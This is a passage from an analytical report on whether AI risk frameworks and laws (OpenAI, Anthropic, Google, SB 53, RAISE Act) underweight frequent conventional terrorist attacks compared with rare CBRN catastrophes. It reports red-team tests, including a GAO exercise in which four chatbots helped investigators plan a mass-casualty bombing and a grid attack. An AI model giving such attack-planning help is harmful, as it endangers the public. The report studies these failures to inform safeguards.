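The forecasters also disagreed widely before they saw the results. A quarter of them put the yearly chance at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is 200 times higher. At the lower figure, or 1 in 20,000, an attack would have to kill ten million people for its expected toll to match 500 extra deaths a year from ordinary attacks. Most outbreaks would kill fewer, and AI would add only part of the risk, so anyone who accepts the lower estimate should expect the ordinary attacks to cause more deaths than the added pandemic risk. Someone who accepts the upper estimate would conclude the opposite if AI accounted for at least half of the risk, even if every outbreak killed only slightly more than 100,000 people.

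## Do current AI rules and safeguards favour rare extremes?

The rules that AI companies apply before releasing a model mostly concern rare, extreme harm. Companies test whether a new model could help with CBRN weapons, large cyberattacks and a few other dangers. They leave shootings and ordinary bombings to usage policies, monitoring and account bans, which work mainly after release. Recent American laws divide harms in much the same way, although their death thresholds are low enough that they seem to cover many conventional attacks.

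### Where companies and laws draw the line

In a footnote to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI explains that it chose a high threshold, thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so that the most severe risks would receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with many smaller harms. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework for regulators in May 2026 and wrote that the first "remains the foundation" of its approach.

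Anthropic's policy gives no number for "catastrophic risk". Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and covers legal definitions in separate documents. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons refers to events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed millions of people.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no number either, but in April 2026 Google added a lower tier for harm that is "significant but not severe". Among misuse risks, only CBRN attacks have this tier. A small chemical attack could therefore fall within it, but a shooting that killed as many people would not. Google may add tiers for other risks later.

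The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, uses a much lower figure. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act has the same definition, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

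Besides a numerical threshold, the California definition requires that the AI was involved in a particular way. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says the model must have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committed a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The Paris attacks of 2015 killed far more than 50 people, but they would fall outside the definition even if a chatbot had helped to plan them, because its advice would have concerned guns and bombs and people would have carried out the attacks.

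The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, names four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It sets no death-toll threshold. OpenAI built its second framework around the same four risks.

| Document | Date of current version | Number that defines the harm | Are conventional attacks a listed category? |
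|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, from a single incident | No |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | July 2026 | None | No |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | April 2026 | None | No |
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | No |
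| New York, RAISE Act | March 2026 | Same as California | No |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | None | No |

The last column matters more than the numbers. If OpenAI lowered its threshold from thousands of deaths to 50, its testing would still not cover mass shootings, because its frameworks have no category for them.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Company frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do. If a model crosses one, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts these with risk thresholds, which set how much risk is too much. One such threshold might be that a system must not raise the chance of a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points.

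Other industries already use such limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

The choice of threshold affects which attacks count. Suppose a regulator allowed an AI model to add no more than ten expected deaths a year. A model would reach that limit by adding one in a million to the yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people, or by making ordinary attacks kill ten more people a year. A capability threshold for biological weapons could detect the first risk but would miss the second.

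Koessler and colleagues note that risk thresholds more commonly use several pairs of likelihood and severity than a single limit on expected deaths. A regulator could set one limit on the likelihood of attacks that kill ten people and a much stricter one for attacks that kill a million, so that a low risk of one could not offset a high risk of the other.

Capability thresholds suit catastrophic attacks better than moderate-harm ones. Very few people could cause a pandemic without help, so a model's ability to help is a reasonable, if rough, guide to the danger. Many people can already carry out a shooting, so the harm depends largely on how many of them try, which no test of a model can measure. The abilities that help with conventional attacks, such as logistics and problem-solving, are also so general that every useful assistant would cross almost any threshold based on them.

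Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, partly because they would help companies spread their safety effort consistently across different risks. But they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are very unreliable and a strict limit could tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. They suggest using risk thresholds to help decide where to set the capability thresholds. This would require a company to state a likelihood of harm, even if only a rough one.

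### What reviewers find missing

Few companies have stated how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no explanation of how to measure them.

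Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. The scores are partly subjective, and they measure written commitments, so a company could be more careful in practice than its framework suggests.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Companies tended to work through fixed categories such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Such categories would also leave out terrorists' use of AI with ordinary weapons, even though that risk is already known.

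The frameworks have changed since then. Anthropic (2026) now publishes reports that it says "quantify risk" across all its released models. OpenAI estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But the tiers that trigger its CBRN safeguards are still defined by capabilities, such as giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Google's main CBRN threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but specifies no amount or time period.

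Google does consider how often related events have happened, and how severe they were, when it later decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. However, this step applies only to models that have reached a threshold in one of its listed areas, so a rise in AI-assisted shootings would not trigger it.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* traces such omissions to the planning stage, when an organisation decides which harms to examine and how much risk to accept. Established safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, whatever the cause. The paper finds that most AI organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. If a company omits a type of attack at this stage, it has no reason to estimate that attack's likelihood later.

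The new laws do little to fill this gap because they largely enforce what companies have written. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but vague commitments are harder to break, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

### How companies handle moderate harm

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, arguing that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. It said it would instead restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and monitor released models for violations, according to Fortune (2025). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument unconvincing, although he agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society as a whole.

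Companies use similar tools against conventional violence. Their usage policies forbid it, and they train models to refuse harmful requests. Automated systems look for suspicious conversations, staff review some of them, and the company may ban the user or tell the police.

Protections against chemical and biological weapons go further. Anthropic uses separate classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, and exempts only trusted users. It also pays outsiders to find weaknesses and guards the model against theft. A plausible reason is that dangerous biological knowledge is specialised, so a company can block much of it without hindering other users too much. Questions about travel, crowds or tools are usually innocent, and are dangerous only when the person asking intends harm.

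Judging someone's intentions takes time and context. ASIS International describes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three classmates in May 2025. A company has many chances to notice danger over months of conversation, but it may have none when someone asks only two or three questions.

Police referral is the most contested of these measures. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's stated practice was to consider telling the police when its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It decided the future attacker's conversations did not meet that standard, so it only blocked the account. After the shooting, OpenAI contacted the Canadian police and promised to loosen its referral criteria. The family of a child critically wounded in the attack has sued the company.

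The case shows that a ban takes away the chatbot but leaves the person free to act. Referral can reach the person, but it also catches many people who would never attack anyone. Suppose 10 of a company's 10 million users are planning an attack, and its system flags nine of them along with 1 in 1,000 of the other users. The company then has about 10,000 false alarms to sort through.

| Referral standard (invented numbers) | Real plotters reported | Other people reported | Share of reports that are right |
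|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 | 100 | 5.7% |
| Looser | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

In this example, the looser standard finds two more plotters but also reports 400 more harmless people to the police. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many plotters go on to attack and how the police treat the reports. The trade-off is hardest for moderate-harm attacks, because hostile remarks about ordinary violence are common and only a tiny fraction lead to an attack.

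### Two tests of the safeguards

Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 AI models with requests related to terrorism and judged 32% of the responses usable, which suggests that refusals fail often enough to matter. But this average is a poor guide to any particular model, and the most weakly protected models may matter more because attackers can choose which model to use.

"Usable" also does not mean that a response would give an attacker anything they could not find without AI.

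Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, posed as members of the public to test the chatbots Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. The GAO released the results in November 2026 in its report *Artificial Intelligence*. All four chatbots helped the investigators plan a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the power grid, according to *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026). *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that the companies' guardrails did not prevent the investigators from developing detailed plans.

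The GAO described the plans as viable, but nobody carried them out. A covert test with a few scenarios can show that safeguards fail, but not how often. The investigators were also skilled professionals, and a typical attacker might have got less from the same chatbots.

Even so, the two tests fill a gap in the companies' frameworks. None of the misuse categories that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test before release covers bombings, however many people they would kill. An attack on the grid could easily cause more than $1 billion in damage, but it would not count under the California definition if people carried it out and a chatbot only helped plan it.

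### Could strict safeguards push misuse elsewhere?

Strict safeguards against catastrophic attacks might increase attacks of other kinds. If a chatbot refuses to discuss a biological weapon but helps with a conventional attack, the conventional attack becomes easier by comparison. On this argument, some attackers would then switch, as some did after airports introduced metal detectors.

This would happen on a significant scale only if several conditions held. Some people seeking catastrophic weapons would have to depend on the chatbot, so that a refusal stopped them when a lack of materials or skill had not. They would have to find an ordinary attack an acceptable substitute, which Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda apparently did not. They would also have to get help with the ordinary attack or be able to carry it out without help. And they would have to change methods instead of looking for the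 same advice elsewhere.

AI companies already recognise in their frameworks that misuse may move from one model to another. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. According to Fortune, OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. None of the three companies' frameworks covers misuse moving between types of attack.

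Suppose, using invented numbers, that safeguards block 80 people a year who want help with a catastrophic attack. Of these, 30 give up, 30 find help elsewhere and continue, and 20 attempt a moderate-harm attack instead. The safeguards have then prevented 50 catastrophic attempts and caused 20 moderate-harm ones. If each moderate-harm attempt causes five expected deaths, as in the earlier examples, those 20 attempts cause 100 expected deaths.

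The safeguards save lives overall if each catastrophic attempt would have caused more than two expected deaths (100 ÷ 50). If each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of killing 10,000 people, as in the earlier example, the safeguards prevent 5,000 deaths and cause 100. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, they prevent 50 and cause 100. Displacement could therefore make strict safeguards harmful only if catastrophic attempts had almost no chance of success. Even then, companies could strengthen their safeguards against conventional attacks without weakening the others.

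No direct evidence shows that this displacement happens. Binder's 12 plotters who moved from CBRN weapons to conventional ones did so for other reasons. The public cases of attackers using AI do not show anyone turning to an easier method after a refusal. AI companies could look for this pattern in their records, but they would not see what a user did on another service or offline.

Safeguards against catastrophic attacks could also reduce more moderate ones. Monitoring designed to catch someone interested in biological weapons may reveal other violent plans, and an account ban stops the user from getting help with any kind of attack. Criminologists have found that some preventive measures also reduce crimes they did not target. A more plausible downside of the current priorities is that staff time and testing go to CBRN weapons, leaving less for conventional attacks, but no company has published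 figures showing how large this effect is.

### Counting frequency and severity in cyberattacks

Cybersecurity offers an example of a risk assessment that includes both frequent and severe attacks. In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, and other organisations modelled nine types of cyberattack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the risk from each type into four factors:

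yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

This is the expected-harm formula with the number of attempts split in two, separating people who start attacking because of AI from existing attackers who attack more often. Small changes in each factor can also combine into a large one. If AI raised all four factors by 20%, an invented figure, expected damage would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

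The researchers first used records of past attacks and expert review to estimate the damage with little or no use of AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had AI with a given score on two tests of hacking skill. For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. AI systems playing the part of experts supplied estimates for the models on a larger scale. The researchers combined the estimates in a simulation that carried the uncertainty through to the final result.

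In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised the total risk. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the models. AI increased both the number of attacks and their effectiveness, and it did not consistently favour either unskilled or skilled attackers. If violent attacks followed the same pattern, a framework that covered only the worst outcomes would miss much of the change. But the comparison is loose, because cyberattacks are far more common than terrorist attacks and attackers can easily repeat them.

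Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they would do, than about the chance of success. The AI estimators often gave lower figures than the humans. The number of attackers is also the factor that matters most for frequent, moderate-harm violence and the one that tests of a model's capabilities reveal least about.

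## Should risk assessment give more weight to frequent, moderate attacks?

Ryan Brobst, the defence analyst who expects AI to matter most for conventional attacks, wants AI companies to give them about the same importance as CBRN weapons. In a September 2026 Breaking Defense article, he asks companies to hire specialists in terrorism and conventional weapons, and to assess risks by probability as well as size. He gives four reasons: conventional attacks already kill thousands of people a year, attackers already use AI for them, attackers' lack of competence limits the death toll, and AI companies give these attacks less attention than CBRN weapons. All four are at least partly true, but they don't show how many deaths an AI company could prevent.

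### Brobst's four premises

Conventional weapons cause most terrorism deaths, but attackers would have killed many of the same people without AI. An AI company can prevent only the deaths its own models would contribute to. If AI had made terrorism 1% deadlier in 2025, it would have added about 56 deaths to the 5,582 on record, or about 560 if it had made terrorism 10% deadlier. Nobody has measured which figure is closer to the truth.

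Societies can also absorb moderate-harm attacks to some extent. A shooting leaves hospitals, courts and police working, so they can treat the wounded and prepare for the next attack. Governments also adapt. The CSIS brief describes how Britain responded to the IRA's bombs in the 1970s and 1980s by developing ways to inspect and disarm them remotely. It predicts that AI will help police and intelligence agencies as well as attackers.

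But absorbing an attack is expensive. The shooting at Tumbler Ridge killed eight people and injured 27. According to the South Korean legal column 정 (2026), in *[AI &amp; LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, victims, families and school staff have filed 37 lawsuits over it, and the province of British Columbia is suing OpenAI to recover what the attack cost the public. Absorbing attacks is also hardest where they are most common. Most terrorism deaths occur in countries at war, which often have weak emergency services.

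The Nigerian interviews and the public cases show that attackers use AI, but none of this evidence measures how much AI helps them. Brobst's argument therefore depends heavily on his claim about competence, which connects the use of AI to additional deaths. He points out that many attacks fail because of technical incompetence and poor logistics, and argues that better access to information can overcome both.

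The usual objection is that much of this information is already public, so a single developer adds little risk. Brobst replies that making information easier to get raises the chance that someone will use it. Both claims can be true. If a chatbot refuses 100 would-be attackers and 90 of them find the same information elsewhere, the refusals hinder only ten people but may still prevent some attacks. No published trial has measured what share of would-be attackers give up after a refusal.

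OpenAI has partly accepted Brobst's reply. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), it announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks, even when the detail is available elsewhere online. OpenAI's earlier *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes its other measures against ordinary violence, including refusals, bans, police referrals and training its models to notice warning signs that build up over long conversations.

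These measures make it hard to say that OpenAI neglects conventional attacks. Brobst points out that AI companies have hired many CBRN specialists, repeatedly mention CBRN threats in their risk reports, and fund outside work on them. This evidence could leave out staff who deal with ordinary violence as part of content moderation. His point is stronger about risk assessment. Under the companies' risk frameworks, a model that can help with CBRN weapons may need extra safeguards or have its release delayed, but there is no equivalent category for bombings or shootings.

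### Learning from frequent attacks

Another reason to give moderate-harm attacks more weight is that people can count them. A company can predict how many AI-assisted attacks will happen, compare that with the actual number, and correct the prediction. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that risk-management standards recommend this kind of comparison. The company can also change its safeguards and check whether fewer attackers get through.

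OpenAI's recent history shows how a company can learn from attacks, though its changes came too late for the people killed or injured. After the Las Vegas explosion, it set up an internal channel to bring worrying activity to its investigators, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence, is there a duty to warn?* (2026). After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it promised to loosen its criteria for contacting the police, and between July and September 2026 it alerted them more than 200 times.

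### The burden on lawful users

Stronger safeguards against ordinary violence affect many people who will never attack anyone. OpenAI's limits on answers about past attacks apply whatever the user's reason for asking, so they also restrict historians, journalists and students. People can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to recognise warning signs.

Reports to the police can do more serious harm. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days after OpenAI passed information to the FBI. His lawyer denies his guilt and says investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Nobody has published enough to tell whether the referral saved a child's life or put a man in jail over words he never meant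 to act on.

Brobst recommends that companies go further than OpenAI does and work with police and intelligence agencies to identify accounts used for illicit purposes, even when the conversations themselves do not break the company's rules. American law generally bars technology companies from disclosing users' conversations without a judge's permission, with exceptions such as emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. His proposal would therefore need either a narrow definition of which accounts it covers or a change in the law.

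Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, wants lawmakers to require chatbot companies to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do for transactions that may involve crime. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, objects that this could turn companies into agents of the government and make their investigations unconstitutional searches. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warns that more reports might overwhelm the police. Some of the reports would be about fiction writers and researchers who test chatbots.

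### The case for guarding against extremes

The main reason to focus on catastrophic attacks is that a few very large events can cause much of the total harm. This is more plausible for engineered pandemics than for bombings and shootings, where past attacks suggest that moderate-harm attacks cause most of the deaths. Byman and Subrahmanian think AI will mostly produce modest gains for ordinary attackers, but they still write in the CSIS brief that "small probabilities combined with catastrophic consequences justify sustained vigilance".

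Catastrophic attacks may also be impossible to reverse. Unlike a gunman, whom police can stop, a contagious disease can't be recalled once it has spread widely. A country that loses its government or a large part of its population may never fully recover, and a simple count of deaths leaves this out.

Society may not get a chance to learn from a first catastrophe. OpenAI could change its referral rules after a shooting because the next attack was likely to be of similar size, but a company that improved its safeguards only after an AI-assisted pandemic would be too late. Safeguards against catastrophic attacks therefore have to rely on forecasts and tests, even uncertain ones.

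Few organisations can prevent an attack with an engineered disease. They include AI companies, laboratories and sellers of synthetic DNA. Many more people can reduce the toll of shootings, including relatives, teachers, gun sellers, police officers and hospital staff. Others may therefore make up part of the difference if an AI company neglects ordinary violence, but there may be nobody to do so if it neglects biological weapons.

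### Opportunity cost and failed warnings

Glazzard and his co-authors accept that counterterrorism must include preparing for unlikely, severe events, but they see drawbacks in dwelling on hypothetical catastrophes. One is that money and attention devoted to AI-enabled terrorism can't be used for anything else. They think cyberattacks by hostile states and organised criminals may be much likelier and more harmful. This argument does not support Brobst's proposal, because it would move resources away from every kind of AI-assisted terrorism unless the evidence justified using them there.

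The other harm is self-reinforcing public alarm. Glazzard and his co-authors borrow the idea of an "availability cascade" from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so they repeat it more, and governments may act on a belief that nobody has checked. Their main example is the fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction, which was a major part of the British and American case for invading Iraq in 2003.

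President Obama warned in 2009 that terrorists could attack with a few keystrokes, but no one has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. While leaders warned about such threats, attackers were learning how much harm they could do with knives and vehicles.

AI security research has a similar history. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) describes a decade of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to fool an AI system. The paper that started the field has more than 18,000 citations, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of an attacker using the field's standard technique to cause harm in a working product. People who wanted to fool cameras used simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

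However, a record of failed warnings is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the yearly chance of a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction that killed thousands were 1%. The chance of 20 years without one would be about 82% (0.99^20). Even at a yearly chance of 5%, it would be about 36%. The years since 2003 therefore count against predictions of an imminent attack, but they do little to show whether the yearly risk is 1% or 0.01%.

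Past attacks also provide little evidence about a capability that has since changed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda noted that the FBI had seen no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Later in 2025, Murray and colleagues estimated that AI was raising the risk in seven of the nine types of cyberattack they modelled.

But if past rarity never counted as evidence, we could justify spending on any imaginable threat. Spending on a rare threat requires some evidence that the relevant capability has changed. For biological weapons, there is fairly strong evidence that AI helps novices with knowledge and planning tasks done on a computer, and much weaker evidence that it helps them in a laboratory. This justifies concern about catastrophic attacks, but it does not show that they deserve nearly all the attention.

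### Harm beyond deaths

Terrorists want to frighten people, so the number of deaths understates the harm they do. Byman and Subrahmanian argue that the mental toll of an attack often matters more than its tactical effect, and that terrorists often try to provoke governments or communities into self-damaging responses. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, amateur investigators online falsely named a university student as a suspect, and people tried to organise a manhunt. AI-generated images and videos could make such confusion worse.

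Counting indirect harm could greatly increase the weight of moderate-harm attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public reaction to an attack does as much harm as 50 deaths, whatever the attack's size. One hundred attacks that kill five people each would then cause harm equivalent to 5,500 deaths instead of 500, an 11-fold increase. A single attack that killed 10,000 people would cause harm equivalent to 10,050 deaths, an increase of 0.5%.

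Reactions grow with the size of an attack. The response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 included a war in Afghanistan, and the fears that followed helped make the case for another in Iraq. Indirect harm could therefore add weight to either moderate or catastrophic attacks, so a risk assessment would have to estimate it separately for each.

Brobst also counts harm to the AI industry. He expects a major AI-assisted attack to increase public anxiety and make heavy-handed rules more likely, including compulsory data collection, export controls and limits on distributing models. Some people would welcome such rules and not count them as harm. Byman and Subrahmanian are more worried about surveillance, which could begin as counterterrorism and grow into political monitoring. An assessment that counts the fear caused by attacks should also count the harm done by countermeasures.

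### What the next dollar prevents

To decide where its next million dollars should go, a company needs to know how many deaths the money would prevent in each area. Even a perfect estimate of total expected harm would not be enough, because that total includes harm that no available safeguard would prevent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's models add 1,000 expected deaths a year through catastrophic attacks and 200 through moderate-harm ones. The company already has the most effective protections against catastrophic misuse, so another $1 million would remove only 0.2% of that risk, or 2 expected deaths a year. It has done much less about moderate-harm attacks, where another $1 million would remove 5% of the risk, or 10 expected deaths a year. The next $1 million should therefore go toward preventing moderate-harm attacks, even though they add fewer expected deaths overall.

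If each further million removes 5% of the remaining moderate-harm risk, the returns diminish: the second million prevents 9.5 deaths and the third about 9. The company should keep funding the prevention of moderate-harm attacks until it has spent $32 million, when that risk has fallen to about 39 deaths a year. The catastrophic risk is then about 26 times as large, but it becomes the better place for the next million only at this point.

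This result depends on the estimate of catastrophic risk, which is the least certain number in the example. The table shows how many expected deaths a year the company would prevent with its next $32 million if the true catastrophic risk were ten times lower or higher than the company estimates.

| Use of the next $32 million (invented numbers) | Catastrophic risk of 100 deaths a year | Catastrophic risk of 1,000 | Catastrophic risk of 10,000 |
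|---|---|---|---|
| All on moderate-harm attacks | 161 | 161 | 161 |
| Half on each | 115 | 143 | 427 |
| All on catastrophic attacks | 6 | 62 | 621 |

Underestimating the catastrophic risk leads to more preventable deaths than overestimating it. If the company spends everything on moderate-harm attacks and the risk turns out to be 10,000, it prevents 460 fewer deaths than it could have. If it spends everything on catastrophic attacks and the risk turns out to be 100, it prevents 155 fewer.

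If the company thinks all three figures are equally likely, the average catastrophic risk is 3,700 deaths a year, and spending another million dollars on it prevents 7.4 deaths. The first few million should still go to moderate-harm attacks, where each million prevents up to 10 deaths. The best split of the $32 million is about $7 million for moderate-harm attacks and $25 million for catastrophic ones. Uncertainty therefore strengthens the case for protecting against catastrophic attacks, though some of the budget should still go to moderate-harm ones.

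Outsiders cannot do this calculation for a real company because AI companies do not publish what they spend on preventing each type of misuse or how well each safeguard works. Brobst may well be right that the next dollar would do more good against conventional attacks, because companies have put less into testing for them. But the death toll from these attacks cannot show that he is right.

### Three ways to assess both

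A company or regulator could measure every type of attack on one scale, such as expected deaths per year. It would then have to state how likely each type is, as Brobst wants, and would assess bombings and shootings alongside biological weapons. Of the three designs, only this one would let it directly compare the value of spending on different risks.

A common scale makes very uncertain numbers look comparable to reliable ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that a single score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when people use it to compare different kinds of risk or allocate resources. Forecasters' estimates of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic differed by a factor of 200 or more, so the ranking could depend mostly on whom the company asked.

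Showing a range for each risk would help, as would robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning that tests each option against many plausible futures and favours options that do reasonably well in most of them. The table above is a very small example.

Regulators could avoid comparing frequent, moderate attacks with rare, catastrophic ones by setting separate rules for each class. For each, they could set a level of risk that is never acceptable and require companies to reduce lower risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Many safety-critical industries already use this principle. Separate rules would keep an uncertain pandemic estimate from diverting attention from ordinary violence, and a run of shootings from diverting money from biosecurity.

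Separate rules would make it harder to move resources to where they do the most good. In the example, when the catastrophic risk is 1,000, splitting the money evenly prevents 143 deaths, while spending it all against moderate-harm attacks prevents 161. The classes also need boundaries, and some attacks would be hard to classify, such as a small chemical attack or a conventional bombing that kills hundreds.

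Risk assessment could keep capability thresholds for catastrophic attacks and use incident rates for the rest. Companies would keep testing what their models can do, because they can't wait for a pandemic before acting. Moderate-harm attacks happen often enough to count, so companies would track them and tighten safeguards when the rate rose. Lukošiūtė and Swanda make a related argument about cyberattacks, that capability tests measure risk only when combined with how often attackers use a capability and how much harm they do.

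Companies publish far too little data to calculate a usable incident rate. As Rijo points out, OpenAI reported more than 200 police referrals without giving a figure for an earlier quarter, a breakdown by country or type of threat, the number of users, or the results. The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027 but has not said which figures it will contain. The number of referrals also depends on the company's decisions, not only on users' behaviour. Chance alone would rarely change the number by more than about 40 from one quarter to the next, but a looser referral standard could easily do so.

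Many public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, so they tend to contain the cases that attracted the most attention, which may not be the most common or the most harmful.

Companies also have legal reasons not to screen conversations too closely. According to the South Korean column, a company that screens conversations for danger may bear more legal responsibility than one that never does. It could face a negligence claim if it fails to report a threat, or a privacy claim if it reports one. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring every large developer to publish the same counts, using the same definitions. Publishing totals would not require companies to send any more users' names to the police.

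Counting incidents would still be too slow for the deadliest conventional attacks. Attacks that kill a hundred people are rare enough that several years could pass before a rise became visible, and each additional one would be a disaster. Companies could test models for help with those attacks before release, as thoroughly as they do for CBRN weapons, and use incident rates for the more common attacks that kill a few people. Brobst's request for specialists in conventional weapons makes most sense here, because someone would have to design the tests and judge whether a model's answers would help an attacker.
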